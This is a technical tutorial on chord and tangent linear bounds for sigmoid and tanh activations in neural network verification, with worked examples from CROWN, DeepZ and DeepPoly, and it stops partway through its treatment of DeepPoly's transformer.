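# Tangent and chord linear bounds for sigmoid and tanh activations in neural network verification

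## What a verifier needs from a bound on one neuron

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a chosen region. A program that searches for such proofs is called a verifier. Many verifiers replace each curved function in the network with two straight lines, one that never runs below the curve and one that never runs above it, because straight lines are easier than curves to combine across thousands of neurons. For sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped functions common in neural networks, the lines are usually chords, which join two points of the curve, or tangents, which touch it at one point and have the same slope there.

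### The task

Image classification is the standard test case. Nobody can formally specify which pictures show a dog, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could would probably not need a network. It is easier to specify robustness, which means that small changes to an image should not change the predicted class. Given an image x₀ and a number ε, each pixel may change by at most ε. Distance is then the largest change to any single pixel, which Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) list as the L∞ norm in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. The allowed images form a box around x₀, and the network is robust at x₀ if it assigns all of them the same class.

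Checking every input in the box is infeasible. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, which introduced the verifier DeepPoly, that the box would hold 2⁷⁸⁴ images even if each pixel could take only two values.

The proof has to use the network's formula instead. A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, giving z = Wh + b. It then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each entry of z. Each entry is the pre-activation of one neuron, and the function's output for that entry is the neuron's activation. The last layer usually has no activation function and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest score.

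The predicted class has score f_c and a rival class has score f_t. The rival never overtakes the predicted class if the difference v = f_t − f_c stays at or below zero on the whole box. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats verification as the problem of finding the largest violation v that any input in the box can cause. The verifier repeats this for every rival class.

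Finding that maximum exactly is very hard. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers a family of networks that includes those with sigmoid and tanh activations. It proves that an algorithm that settles every such verification question exists if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. Tarski's problem asks whether some procedure can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. It dates from the 1950s and was still open when the paper was written.

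Allowing a small error makes the question decidable, but it remains computationally hard. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification with a tolerance is NP-complete for tanh and sigmoid networks even when no layer has more than six neurons. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. For ReLU, the simpler activation function max(0, x), exact verification is NP-complete with layers of only four neurons.

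So most verifiers for large networks compute only an upper limit on v. If the limit is at or below zero, the property is proved. If it is above zero, the result is inconclusive, because the true maximum may still be negative. Such a method is sound, meaning, in the words of Meng and colleagues, that "every statement it can prove is indeed true", but incomplete, because it fails to prove some true statements.

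This trade makes verification much faster. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, a verifier built on pairs of lines, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. They reported that Reluplex, an exact solver, could take several hours on a ReLU network of 300 neurons, while CROWN produced a bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

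### Sigmoid and tanh

The two functions are

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

Both rise everywhere and flatten out at the two ends. Sigmoid runs from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. Their derivatives, which give the slope of the tangent at each point, are

sigmoid′(x) = sigmoid(x) · (1 − sigmoid(x))

tanh′(x) = 1 − tanh²(x)

The slopes of sigmoid and tanh are greatest at x = 0, where they equal 1/4 and 1 respectively. A program that has already computed the function's value can get the slope with one multiplication and one subtraction. At x = 2, for example, tanh is 0.964 and its slope is 1 − 0.964², or about 0.07.

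The two curves are the same curve at different scales. Multiplying the top and bottom of the tanh formula by e⁻ˣ gives (1 − e⁻²ˣ) / (1 + e⁻²ˣ), and hence

tanh(x) = 2 · sigmoid(2x) − 1

Linear bounds carry over in the same way. If the line az + b is an upper bound on sigmoid for z between 2l and 2u, then the line 4ax + (2b − 1) is an upper bound on tanh for x between l and u. A construction that works for one function therefore works for the other, so s(x) can stand for either.

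### Soundness of a pair of lines

A verifier does not need lines that enclose the curve everywhere. It first establishes the neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u], a pair of proven limits on the number that enters the activation function as the input ranges over the whole box. The definition that Zhang and colleagues give then asks for a lower line L and an upper line U with

L(z) ≤ s(z) ≤ U(z) for every z in [l, u]

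Beyond l and u the lines may cross the curve freely, since the pre-activation never gets there.

Take tanh on [−1, 2], with these two lines:

U(z) = 0.82z + 0.06

L(z) = 0.58z − 0.21

Both lines are sound. The upper line is closest to the curve at the left end, where the line is at −0.760 and the curve is at −0.762. The lower line is closest near z = −0.77, where it is about 0.01 below the curve. Rounding its constant to −0.20 would put the line about 0.0003 above the curve there, and even an error that small would invalidate any proof that used the line.

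### Back-substitution

Back-substitution turns these pairs of lines into a limit on v. The verifier writes v as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations and works backwards through the network, replacing each activation function with one of its two lines. For an upper limit on v, it uses the upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. For a lower limit, the choices swap.

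After the swap, the expression is linear in the pre-activations. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the verifier substitutes that sum, collects terms and repeats the swap for that layer. No step lowers the expression's value, so the final expression in terms of the inputs is at least as large as v at every point of the box.

A network with two inputs and two tanh neurons is enough to show this. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−0.75, 0.75], and let the pre-activations be

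z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

Both have the interval [−1, 2], so the lines above apply to both. Suppose the rival class scores tanh(z₁) and the predicted class scores tanh(z₂) + 1.7. The violation is

v = tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂) − 1.7

The first neuron has coefficient +1 and takes its upper line. The second has coefficient −1 and takes its lower line:

v ≤ (0.82z₁ + 0.06) − (0.58z₂ − 0.21) − 1.7

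Inserting the formulas for z₁ and z₂ and collecting terms leaves

v ≤ 0.24x₁ + 1.40x₂ − 1.31

A linear function is easy to maximise over a box because each input with a positive coefficient goes to its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient goes to its lower limit. Here both inputs go to 0.75, so the maximum is 0.18 + 1.05 − 1.31 = −0.08. Since this is negative, the rival's score can never exceed the correct one, which completes the proof.

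Plain interval arithmetic fails on the same network. It bounds tanh(z₁) from above by 0.964 and tanh(z₂) from below by −0.762, which gives v ≤ 0.03. These bounds are reached at z₁ = 2 and z₂ = −1, which require x₁ = 0.75 and x₁ = −0.75 respectively, so no single input produces both. Back-substitution keeps x₁ as a variable until the end, so most of x₁'s effect cancels.

A verifier can also get a tighter bound on the margin between two output scores by bounding their difference directly. In a small ReLU network that Singh and colleagues work through by hand, bounding each output separately puts the winning margin between −1 and 5.5, which doesn't prove that the margin is always positive. When they trace the difference of the outputs back through the network as one expression, the margin lies between 1 and 4.

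The limit of −0.08 is still well above the true maximum of v in the tanh example, which is −0.43. If the predicted class had a head start of 1.5 instead of 1.7, the true maximum would be −0.23 and the network would still be robust, but the verifier could not prove this because it would compute a limit of +0.12.

### How loose lines spread

In the example, the intervals for z₁ and z₂ came straight from the inputs. Deeper in a network, the verifier has to compute each neuron's interval by running back-substitution twice, once for the upper bound and once for the lower, before it can choose that neuron's lines. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN this way, as a forward pass over the layers with a complete backward pass inside each step. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the number of operations at order m²n³, which is large but polynomial.

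This order of work also lets errors build up. For example, if a third tanh neuron in a further layer has the pre-activation tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂), its true range is about [−1.27, 1.27], but back-substitution with the lines above gives [−1.62, 1.62], which is more than a quarter too wide. Raising the upper line by 0.1 keeps it sound but widens the interval to [−1.72, 1.72]. The third neuron's lines must then be sound over that whole interval. Every line that is sound on the wider interval is also sound on the narrower one, but the reverse is not true, so the verifier has fewer lines to choose from and its best choice is generally looser, which in turn widens the intervals in the next layer.

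The same change also makes the proof fail in the two-neuron example, where raising the upper line by 0.1 moves the final limit from −0.08 to +0.02.

### Why one line per side

Several upper lines would enclose a curve more tightly than one and would still be sound, but the number of bounds grows exponentially when the verifier combines neurons. Singh and colleagues explain this with ReLU, which has two natural lower lines on an interval around 0, the constant 0 and the line z. If the next layer adds two such neurons, either line can be used for each, so the sum has four possible lower bounds. A sum with p positive and n negative coefficients has 2ᵖ lower bounds and 2ⁿ upper bounds, since bounding it from above requires a lower line for each neuron with a negative coefficient. A hundred positive coefficients would give about 10³⁰ expressions to carry back to the previous layer, where the branching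 would start again. DeepPoly therefore keeps one line on each side, even though this discards some information about the neuron.

A general solver for linear programs can handle several lines per neuron without listing the combinations, and it can give a tighter bound. But in Zhang and colleagues' 2018 experiments on small ReLU networks, solving a linear program for each neuron took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN. Kern and colleagues note that with exactly two lines per neuron, back-substitution reaches the same bound as the solver under mild conditions, and much faster. With only two lines, however, the bound's tightness depends heavily on where the verifier places them.

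Verifiers that carry a zonotope forward through the network, such as DeepZ, have even less freedom. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. It writes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, which range over [−1, 1] and can be shared between neurons. An activation then becomes a fixed slope times the pre-activation, plus a constant and one new noise term, so the upper and lower lines must have the same slope, whereas back-substitution lets each line have its own.

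## Where the curve bends and which line fits

How the curve bends between l and u determines whether a chord or a tangent bounds it. Sigmoid and tanh bend upward to the left of 0 and downward to the right, so a chord can lie above the curve on one interval and cut through it on another. Comparing the chord's slope with the curve's slope at l and u shows which line to use for the upper bound and which for the lower bound.

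### Convex on the left, concave on the right

A smooth curve is convex where its slope increases from left to right and concave where its slope decreases. The slope of tanh changes at the rate

tanh″(x) = −2 · tanh(x) · (1 − tanh²(x))

The bracket is always positive, so the sign depends only on tanh(x), and the slope rises until x = 0 and falls afterwards. For sigmoid, the slope changes at the rate sigmoid(x) · (1 − sigmoid(x)) · (1 − 2 · sigmoid(x)). This rate changes sign where sigmoid(x) = 1/2, again at x = 0.

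Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, call a continuous function S-shaped if it is convex up to some point and concave beyond it. The derivations below also require the curve to be smooth, increase, and flatten out at both ends. Arctan meets these conditions too, and Zhang and colleagues bound it in CROWN by the same rules as sigmoid and tanh.

### Chords and tangents

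The slope decreases along a concave stretch, so a chord never runs above the curve and a tangent never runs below it. On a convex stretch the slope increases, and both relations are reversed.

Take a chord between the points at a and b on a concave stretch. Its slope is

k = (s(b) − s(a)) / (b − a)

Let g be the height of the curve above the chord. Its slope is s′(x) − k. Since s′ decreases on a concave stretch, g can rise and then fall, but it cannot fall and then rise. Because g is 0 at both a and b, it is never negative between them, so the curve stays on or above the chord.

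On the same stretch, the tangent at any point d lies on or above the curve. To the right of d, the curve's slope is at most s′(d), so the curve rises no faster than the tangent. To the left of d, the curve's slope is at least s′(d), so the curve falls at least as fast as the tangent as x decreases from d.

Turning the graph of a convex stretch upside down makes the curve concave. Chords and tangents remain chords and tangents, but "above" and "below" swap.

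### One-sided intervals

If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave on [l, u], so the chord is a sound lower line and the tangent at any point of the interval is a sound upper line. If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex, so the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line.

The chord is also the best possible line on its side. In the concave case, a sound lower line cannot be above the curve at l or u, so it is at or below the chord at both ends and, because both lines are straight, everywhere in between. No single tangent is best, because any two tangents cross and each is tighter near its own touching point. Verifiers use different rules to choose a tangent.

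ReLU is exactly linear on any interval that avoids 0, so linear bounds there can be exact. Luna, a C++ verifier that LeCates and Wu (2026) introduced in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, saves time by running its slower bounding passes only for neurons whose interval contains 0. For a sigmoid or tanh neuron, linear bounds leave a gap even when the interval lies on one side of 0. On [1, 2], for example, tanh rises about 0.04 above its chord.

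### The critical tangent point

On a mixed interval, a chord or an arbitrary tangent is not automatically sound. For an upper bound on tanh over [−1, 2], the chord is unsound because it is far below the curve at z = 0.77, where the chord is at 0.257 and the curve is at 0.647. The tangent at 0, y = z, is unsound because it is at −1 at the left end, where the curve is at −0.762. The tangent at z = 2 is sound, and at the left end it is at 0.752, well above the curve.

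Somewhere between 0 and 2, then, there is a first touching point that works. To find it, consider the height at which the tangent at d passes the left end of the interval:

h(d) = s(d) − s′(d) · (d − l)

The derivative of h is −s″(d) · (d − l). For d > 0 this is positive, because s″(d) is negative and d is to the right of l. So as the touching point moves right, the tangent's height at l increases. This height starts below s(l), because the tangent at 0 runs below the convex part of the curve. It ends above s(l), because far to the right the tangent is nearly flat and close to the curve's upper limit. Therefore it equals s(l) exactly once.

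The touching point at which this happens is the critical tangent point d*. Setting h(d) equal to s(l) and rearranging gives its defining equation:

s′(d) = (s(d) − s(l)) / (d − l), with d ≥ 0

The left side is the slope of the tangent at d, and the right side is the slope of the chord from the left end to d. At d*, the tangent and chord are the same line. The condition d ≥ 0 rules out the false solution at d = l that appears when a program multiplies out the fraction. Verifiers solve the equation numerically. For l = −1, the solution is d* ≈ 0.458, where the slope is about 0.816.

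Suppose that d* is inside the interval, and let U be the tangent there. Its soundness takes one argument for each part of the curve:

- On [0, u] the curve is concave, and a tangent to a concave curve never runs below it.
- On [l, 0] the curve is convex, so it stays on or below its own chord from l to 0. U meets that chord at l, where both are at s(l). At 0, U is at or above s(0), because 0 also belongs to the concave part. U is therefore on or above the chord from l to 0, and so on or above the curve.

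The same argument applies to every tangent that touches the curve between d* and u, since it is even higher at l. A tangent that touches between 0 and d* is below the curve at l, so it is unsound.

The critical point d* depends on l but not on u. For tanh it is about 0.244 when l = −0.5, 0.458 when l = −1, 0.770 when l = −2 and 1.305 when l = −6. Close to 0, tanh x is nearly x − x³/3, and solving the equation for this cubic gives d* = −l/2. As l moves further left, d* grows much more slowly.

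It is also always less than −l. The curve is symmetric, so its slope is the same at l and −l, and smaller there than anywhere between. The slope at −l is therefore less than that of the chord from l to −l, which equals the curve's average slope over that range. This means the tangent at −l is above the curve at l. So if an interval reaches at least as far to the right of 0 as to the left, its upper line has to be a tangent.

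### When the chord is the upper line

If d* is at or beyond u, no tangent inside the concave part of the interval clears the left end, except the one at u itself when d* = u. In this case the upper line is the chord. A verifier can recognise the case without computing d*. Let k now be the slope of the chord over the whole interval:

k = (s(u) − s(l)) / (u − l)

The height h increases with the touching point, so d* ≥ u exactly when the tangent at u passes the left end at or below s(l). Writing out h(u) ≤ s(l) turns this into

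s′(u) ≥ k

In words, the upper line is the chord when the curve at the right end is at least as steep as the chord.

The chord is then sound because the curve's slope between 0 and u is at least s′(u), and so at least k. Going left from u to 0, the curve therefore drops at least as fast as the chord and stays on or below it. Since the chord is at or above the curve at 0 and meets it at l, the earlier argument about the convex part applies again.

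Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) prove the same result for sigmoid algebraically in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. The height of the chord above the curve changes at the rate k − σ(1 − σ), where σ stands for sigmoid(x). This rate is quadratic in σ, so it is zero at no more than two values of x. It is zero or negative at u by assumption and positive far to the right, where sigmoid flattens out, so one of the zeros is at u or beyond it. The height therefore changes direction at most once inside the interval. Since the height is 0 at both ends, it must rise and then fall, so it is never negative.

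If a program gets this test wrong and uses the critical tangent when d* is beyond u, the line is still sound but looser than necessary. On [−1, 0.3], the critical tangent is at 0.299 at the right end, where the chord and the curve are at 0.291. Using the chord when the interval needs a tangent is more serious because it makes the proof invalid. On [−1, 2], the curve runs up to 0.39 above the chord.

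The slope comparison works at any point d of the concave part. The tangent at d lies on or above the curve at l exactly when s′(d) is no greater than the slope of the chord from l to d. In *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) apply this test at m, the pre-activation value of the unperturbed input. If m is positive and passes, the upper line is the tangent at m. Otherwise, they compare s′(u) with k and use either the critical tangent or the chord.

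### The lower line

Sigmoid and tanh look the same after a half-turn about the point (0, s(0)). The half-turn carries upper lines to lower lines and the interval [l, u] to [−u, −l], so nothing needs a new proof. The critical tangent point for the lower line is on the convex side, and its tangent passes through the right end of the curve:

s′(d) = (s(u) − s(d)) / (u − d), with d ≤ 0

This point depends only on u. For tanh with u = 2 it is about −0.770, the mirror image of the upper point for l = −2, and the slope there is 0.582. Every tangent that touches the curve between l and this point is a sound lower line. If the point is at or to the left of l, the lower line is the chord, and the matching slope test is s′(l) ≥ k.

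Researchers in general optimisation use the same construction. *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (2014) locates the lower critical point by checking how the line from a point x on the curve to the right end crosses the curve at x. The line crosses in one direction if x is to the right of the critical point and in the opposite direction if x is to the left.

### All the cases

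On a mixed interval, the chord cannot be both the upper and the lower line, because that would require both s′(l) ≥ k and s′(u) ≥ k. The slope of the curve increases until x = 0 and decreases afterwards, so it would then be greater than k everywhere between the ends. This is impossible because k is the average slope over the interval. Mixed intervals therefore have three possible combinations of chord and tangent, and one-sided intervals have two.

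| Interval | Slope test | Upper line | Lower line | Example for tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 (concave) | s′(u) < k < s′(l) | tangent anywhere in [l, u] | chord | [1, 2] |
| u ≤ 0 (convex) | s′(l) < k < s′(u) | chord | tangent anywhere in [l, u] | [−2, −1] |
| mixed | s′(l) < k and s′(u) < k | tangent between upper d* and u | tangent between l and lower d* | [−1, 2] |
| mixed | s′(u) < k ≤ s′(l) | tangent between upper d* and u | chord | [−1, 6] |
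| mixed | s′(l) < k ≤ s′(u) | chord | tangent between l and lower d* | [−1, 0.3] |

The three mixed examples all start at −1, where tanh has slope 0.420, and have the same upper critical point, 0.458, but they end at different points.

On [−1, 2] the chord has slope 0.575 and the curve has slope 0.071 at the right end. The curve is flatter than the chord at both ends, so both bounding lines are tangents. The critical tangents are about 0.816z + 0.055 and 0.582z − 0.200. The lines used to prove the two-neuron network robust, 0.82z + 0.06 and 0.58z − 0.21, are slightly looser.

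On [−1, 6] the curve is almost flat at the right end, so the upper line is still a tangent. The long flat stretch lowers the chord's slope to 0.252, which is less than the curve's slope at −1, so the lower line is the chord. The lower critical point for u = 6 is −1.305, which is outside the interval.

The interval [−1, 0.3] barely reaches the concave part. The curve's slope at 0.3 is 0.915, steeper than the chord's slope of 0.810, so the upper line is the chord. The lower line is a tangent, and its critical point is about −0.149, where the slope is 0.978.

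The slope tests for one-sided intervals match the last two rows of the table, so a program can choose between chord and tangent from the three slopes alone. It needs the signs of l and u only to determine where a tangent may touch the curve.

The original papers contain some slips in stating these rules. In their running text, Zhang and colleagues describe the curve as concave on negative intervals, where it is convex, and label the lower line for mixed intervals with the upper line's symbol. Their tables are correct. Bunel and colleagues give the height of the chord's right end as σ(l), but the formula in the same sentence correctly uses σ(u).

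### Checking a given line

Checking a line is easier than finding a good one. Zhong and colleagues use this in PANDA, a system that lets the owner of a network prove its robustness without revealing its weights. The owner searches for the lines outside the cryptographic proof, where computation takes fewer resources, so the proof only has to show that the lines are sound. It does this by checking four inequalities, each at a single point, even though the lines must be sound over the whole interval.

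Checking a few points is enough because of the curve's shape. Let an upper line have slope a between 0 and s′(0). The curve has this slope at exactly two points, −p and p. Between them it is steeper than the line, and outside them it is flatter. From left to right, the gap between line and curve therefore grows until −p, shrinks until p and then grows again. On [l, u] the gap is smallest at l or p, with u replacing p if the interval ends before p. A lower line needs the mirror-image checks at u and −p, with l replacing −p if the interval starts after −p, so the pair needs four checks in total.

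For the line 0.82z + 0.06 on [−1, 2], p is 0.453, and the line is 0.002 above the curve at −1 and 0.007 above it at p. The line 0.58z − 0.21 is 0.014 below the curve at z = 2 and 0.010 below it at z = −0.772. All four gaps are positive, so both lines are sound.

### Envelopes

The concave envelope of the curve on [l, u] is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it. It shows how tight an upper bound can be if it has to be concave but need not be straight. On a mixed interval with d* inside, it has two pieces:

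- from l to d*, the straight line from (l, s(l)) to (d*, s(d*))
- from d* to u, the curve itself

This function is concave because its slope is constant on the straight piece and then decreases. The slope does not jump at d* because the line is tangent to the curve there. The soundness proof for the critical tangent showed that the function is never below the curve. No concave function on or above the curve can be lower. Any such function is at least s(l) at l and at least s(d*) at d*. Because it is concave, it is on or above its own chord between those points, and so on or above the straight piece. From d* to u, the envelope is the curve itself, so no such function can be lower there either.

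If d* ≥ u, the straight piece covers the whole interval and the upper envelope is the chord. On an interval that lies on one side of zero, the upper envelope is the curve if it is concave there and the chord if it is convex. The convex envelope, which bounds the curve from below, is the mirror image.

Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, worked out both envelopes of tanh to optimise chemical processes with neural networks inside their models. They handled the switch to the chord by ending the upper straight piece at min(d*, u) and starting the lower one at max(d*, l), so that one formula covers every mixed interval. Some solvers have no tanh function and must build it from exponentials. Schweidtmann and Mitsos compared four ways of doing this and found that all gave considerably weaker bounds than the envelopes.

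Carrasco and Muñoz, who call d* the tie point, prove that when a verifier narrows an interval by lowering u, the tie point stays where it is until u reaches it, and from then on the envelope is a chord. For example, shrinking [−1, 6] to [−1, 2] leaves the tie point unchanged, and shrinking further to [−1, 0.3] makes the envelope a chord. They also prove that raising l never moves the tie point to the right. For tanh, raising l from −1 to −0.5 moves it from 0.458 to 0.244.

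A verifier that replaces an envelope with a single line loses some tightness. On [−1, 2], the largest gap between the two envelopes of tanh is 0.40, at z = 0.77. By comparison, the two critical tangents are 0.72 apart at z = 2. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) uses the greatest vertical distance between the envelopes to fit a parallelogram around the curve, and finding that distance requires checking only four points.

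Some verifiers keep the whole envelope. Bunel and colleagues pass it to a purpose-built solver that splits the network into small problems, one group for each layer. For sigmoid, the solver can solve each neuron's problem exactly by checking the ends of each piece of the envelope and the points where the slope of the objective is zero, which come from a quadratic formula. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, point out that the region between the envelopes lies within the region between any two sound lines, so an envelope-based solver converges to tighter bounds than back-substitution. Because such solvers are slower, verifiers typically use back-substitution for the many intervals inside the network and save the solver for the output.

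The envelopes are the best bounds only for one neuron considered alone. Carrasco and Muñoz treat the activation function and the weighted sum that feeds it as a single function of several inputs, which can give tighter bounds than treating the activation function separately.

### The upper lines worth considering

Every sound upper line is on or above the concave envelope, because a line is concave and the envelope is the lowest concave function on or above the curve.

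If a sound upper line stays strictly above the envelope on the whole interval, the gap between them has a smallest value greater than 0, and lowering the line by that amount keeps it sound. So a line that cannot be lowered and stay sound must touch the envelope. It must also touch the curve itself, because a line that touches the envelope's straight piece between its ends must run along the whole piece, and both ends of that piece lie on the curve.

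For each slope m, exactly one line touches the curve from above on [l, u]. Its constant is the largest value of s(x) − m · x on that interval. This holds for any activation function, and Kern and colleagues build their method on it. They choose a slope, compute the constant, and then adjust the slope to tighten the bound on the network's output.

When the upper line for an S-shaped curve on a mixed interval is a tangent, only slopes between s′(u) and s′(d*) are worth trying. Each gives a tangent that touches the curve somewhere between d* and u. A steeper line touches the curve only at the left end and is above the critical tangent everywhere else. A line flatter than s′(u) touches only at the right end and is above the tangent at u everywhere else. Interval arithmetic in effect uses such a flatter line. For tanh on [−1, 2], this is the constant 0.964, while the tangent at 2 falls to 0.752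 at the left end.

The tangents that touch between d* and u are therefore the only sound upper lines for which no other sound upper line is at least as low across the whole interval. When the chord is a sound upper line, it is the tightest one, because every other sound upper line is at least as high at both ends.

On a long interval, the choice of tangent makes a large difference. On [−1, 6], the critical tangent meets the curve at the left end but reaches 4.95 at the right end, where tanh is just under 1. The tangent at 6 meets the curve at the right end but is almost horizontal, so it is 1.76 above the curve at the left end.

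## DeepZ and DeepPoly: bounds from the slopes at the two ends

A verifier that uses critical tangents has to solve an equation numerically for every neuron. On a mixed interval, DeepZ and DeepPoly avoid this by using only the curve's height and slope at l and u. Their lines are quick to compute and easy to prove sound, but often very loose.

### The minimum-slope rule

Take the smaller of the two end slopes,

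λ′ = min(s′(l), s′(u))

and draw a line with this slope through each end of the curve:

L(z) = s(l) + λ′ · (z − l)

U(z) = s(u) − λ′ · (u − z)

The slope of an S-shaped curve rises until 0 and falls afterwards, so its smallest value on any interval is at one of the ends. The curve is therefore at least as steep as λ′ everywhere on [l, u]. Singh and colleagues turn this into a short proof for DeepPoly. They write the lower line as an integral and replace λ′ with the curve's own slope, which can only increase the result:

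L(x) = s(l) + ∫ₗˣ λ′ dξ ≤ s(l) + ∫ₗˣ s′(ξ) dξ = s(x)

The same argument, starting from the right end and moving left, proves that the upper line is sound. The proof does not require separate cases for convex, concave and mixed intervals.

For tanh on [−1, 2], the end slopes are 0.420 and 0.071, so λ′ is 0.071 and the lines are

U(z) = 0.071z + 0.823

L(z) = 0.071z − 0.691

The upper line is the tangent at z = 2. The lower line meets the curve at z = −1 but is not a tangent, because the curve is about six times as steep as the line there. At z = 2, the lower line is 1.51 below the curve.

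On [−1, 6] the rule gives a slope of 0.00002, so the lines are almost horizontal, at −0.76 and 1.00, and the bounds are practically the same as those from interval arithmetic. Meng and colleagues point out this tendency towards zero slope in their survey. They consider the rule potentially faster than CROWN's tangents, since it needs no search, but coarser.

### DeepZ's affine form

DeepZ needs parallel lines because it stores each value as an affine form, a centre plus multiples of noise terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on. In the two-neuron network from the first example, both inputs range over [−0.75, 0.75], so x₁ = 0.75ε₁ and x₂ = 0.75ε₂. The pre-activations are

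z₁ = 0.5 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.75ε₂

z₂ = 0.5 + 0.75ε₁ − 0.75ε₂

Adding and subtracting the coefficients' sizes gives each one's interval, 0.5 ± 1.5, or [−1, 2]. The weighted sums in a network are exact in this representation, and only the activation functions need an approximation. For sigmoid and tanh, DeepZ computes

y = λ′ · z + μ₁ + μ₂ · ε_new

μ₁ = ½ · (s(u) + s(l) − λ′ · (u + l))

μ₂ = ½ · (s(u) − s(l) − λ′ · (u − l))

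The line λ′z + μ₁ runs midway between L and U, and μ₂ is half the vertical distance between them. The new noise term ε_new covers everything in between. On [−1, 2], μ₁ is 0.066 and μ₂ is 0.757, so the two activations become

y₁ = 0.101 + 0.053ε₁ + 0.053ε₂ + 0.757ε₃

y₂ = 0.101 + 0.053ε₁ − 0.053ε₂ + 0.757ε₄

The difference y₁ − y₂ is 0.106ε₂ + 0.757ε₃ − 0.757ε₄, which is at most 1.62. The violation v = y₁ − y₂ − 1.7 is therefore at most −0.08, which proves the network robust.

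The shared term ε₁ cancels, as it should, but most of each activation's range comes from its own new noise term, which nothing else in the network can cancel. The form keeps very little information about how the activation depends on the inputs.

### The minimum-area theorem and its condition

Singh and colleagues prove in the DeepZ paper that this form has the smallest area between its two lines among forms whose output range is exactly [s(l), s(u)], the range of the curve itself.

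The condition leaves little to choose. A rising upper line is highest at u, so it has to pass through (u, s(u)), and the lower line has to pass through (l, s(l)). Only the shared slope λ is still free. If λ were greater than s′(u), the upper line would be below the curve just to the left of u. If it were greater than s′(l), the lower line would be above the curve just to the right of l. The area is

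A(λ) = (s(u) − s(l) − λ · (u − l)) · (u − l)

It shrinks as λ grows, so the best choice is the largest sound slope, λ′.

Without the condition, the area can be much smaller. For tanh on [−1, 2], DeepZ's area is 1.514 × 3, or about 4.54. The parallel lines 0.582z + 0.199 and 0.582z − 0.199 are also sound, up to rounding in the last digit, and the area between them is about 1.19. They have the same slope as the lower critical tangent. Making parallel lines steeper than the chord (slope 0.575) brings them closer together until the slope reaches 0.582. At that slope the lower line meets the right end of the curve, so a steeper lower line would have to be shifted down to stay sound.

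The smaller area comes with a wider output range, about [−0.78, 1.36], although tanh never exceeds 1. The worked intervals show the same exchange:

| Interval | DeepZ slope | DeepZ area | Slope of smallest parallelogram | Its area | Its output range | Range of tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 2] | 0.071 | 4.54 | 0.582 | 1.19 | [−0.78, 1.36] | [−0.76, 0.96] |
| [−1, 6] | 0.00002 | 12.33 | 0.252 | 7.31 | [−0.76, 2.04] | [−0.76, 1.00] |
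| [−1, 0.3] | 0.420 | 0.66 | 0.810 | 0.14 | [−0.87, 0.29] | [−0.76, 0.29] |
| [1, 2] | 0.071 | 0.13 | 0.202 | 0.04 | [0.76, 1.01] | [0.76, 0.96] |

Which pair is better depends on the property. In the two-neuron network, the steeper lines give v ≤ −0.429, almost exactly the true maximum of −0.430, because they keep the effect of x₂ and still let x₁ cancel. DeepZ's lines give only v ≤ −0.08. But DeepZ's lines are better for proving that tanh(z₁) stays below 1, since they give an upper bound of 0.964, while the steeper lines give 1.36.

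Later zonotope tools have dropped the condition. *PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020), a framework for training robust networks, uses the slope of the chord to try to minimize the parallelogram's area. This slope is the best choice when the function is convex or concave on the interval, but the area can be slightly larger than necessary when the interval contains both convex and concave parts. For tanh on [−1, 2], the area is 1.22, while the smallest possible is 1.19.

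Choosing the chord's slope μ also means finding where parallel lines of that slope touch the curve. For sigmoid this takes only a quadratic equation. With Y = e⁻ˣ, the condition that the curve has slope μ becomes

μY² + (2μ − 1)Y + μ = 0

and the touching points are minus the logarithms of the two solutions. The solutions multiply to 1, so the points are −p and p. If one of them is outside the interval, the line on that side has to pass through an end of the curve instead.

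Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, use the chord's slope for tanh in a controller that steers a simulated quadrotor with a hanging load through a gate. They represent the quadrotor's uncertain state as a zonotope and pass it through a small tanh network. Their experiments compare this approach with checking a single estimated state, and do not measure how much the choice of slope contributes.

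### DeepPoly's transformer

DeepPoly's two lines don't have to be parallel. Its rule for sigmoid and tanh, which Singh and colleagues call an abstract transformer, uses both λ′ and the chord's slope, λ.

The lower line always passes through the left end of the curve and the upper line through the right end. Only their slopes vary:

| Interval | Slope of lower line | Slope of upper line |
|---|---|---|
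| l > 0 | λ (chord) | λ′ (tangent at u) |
| u ≤ 0 | λ′ (tangent at l) | λ (chord) |
| all others | λ′ | λ′ |

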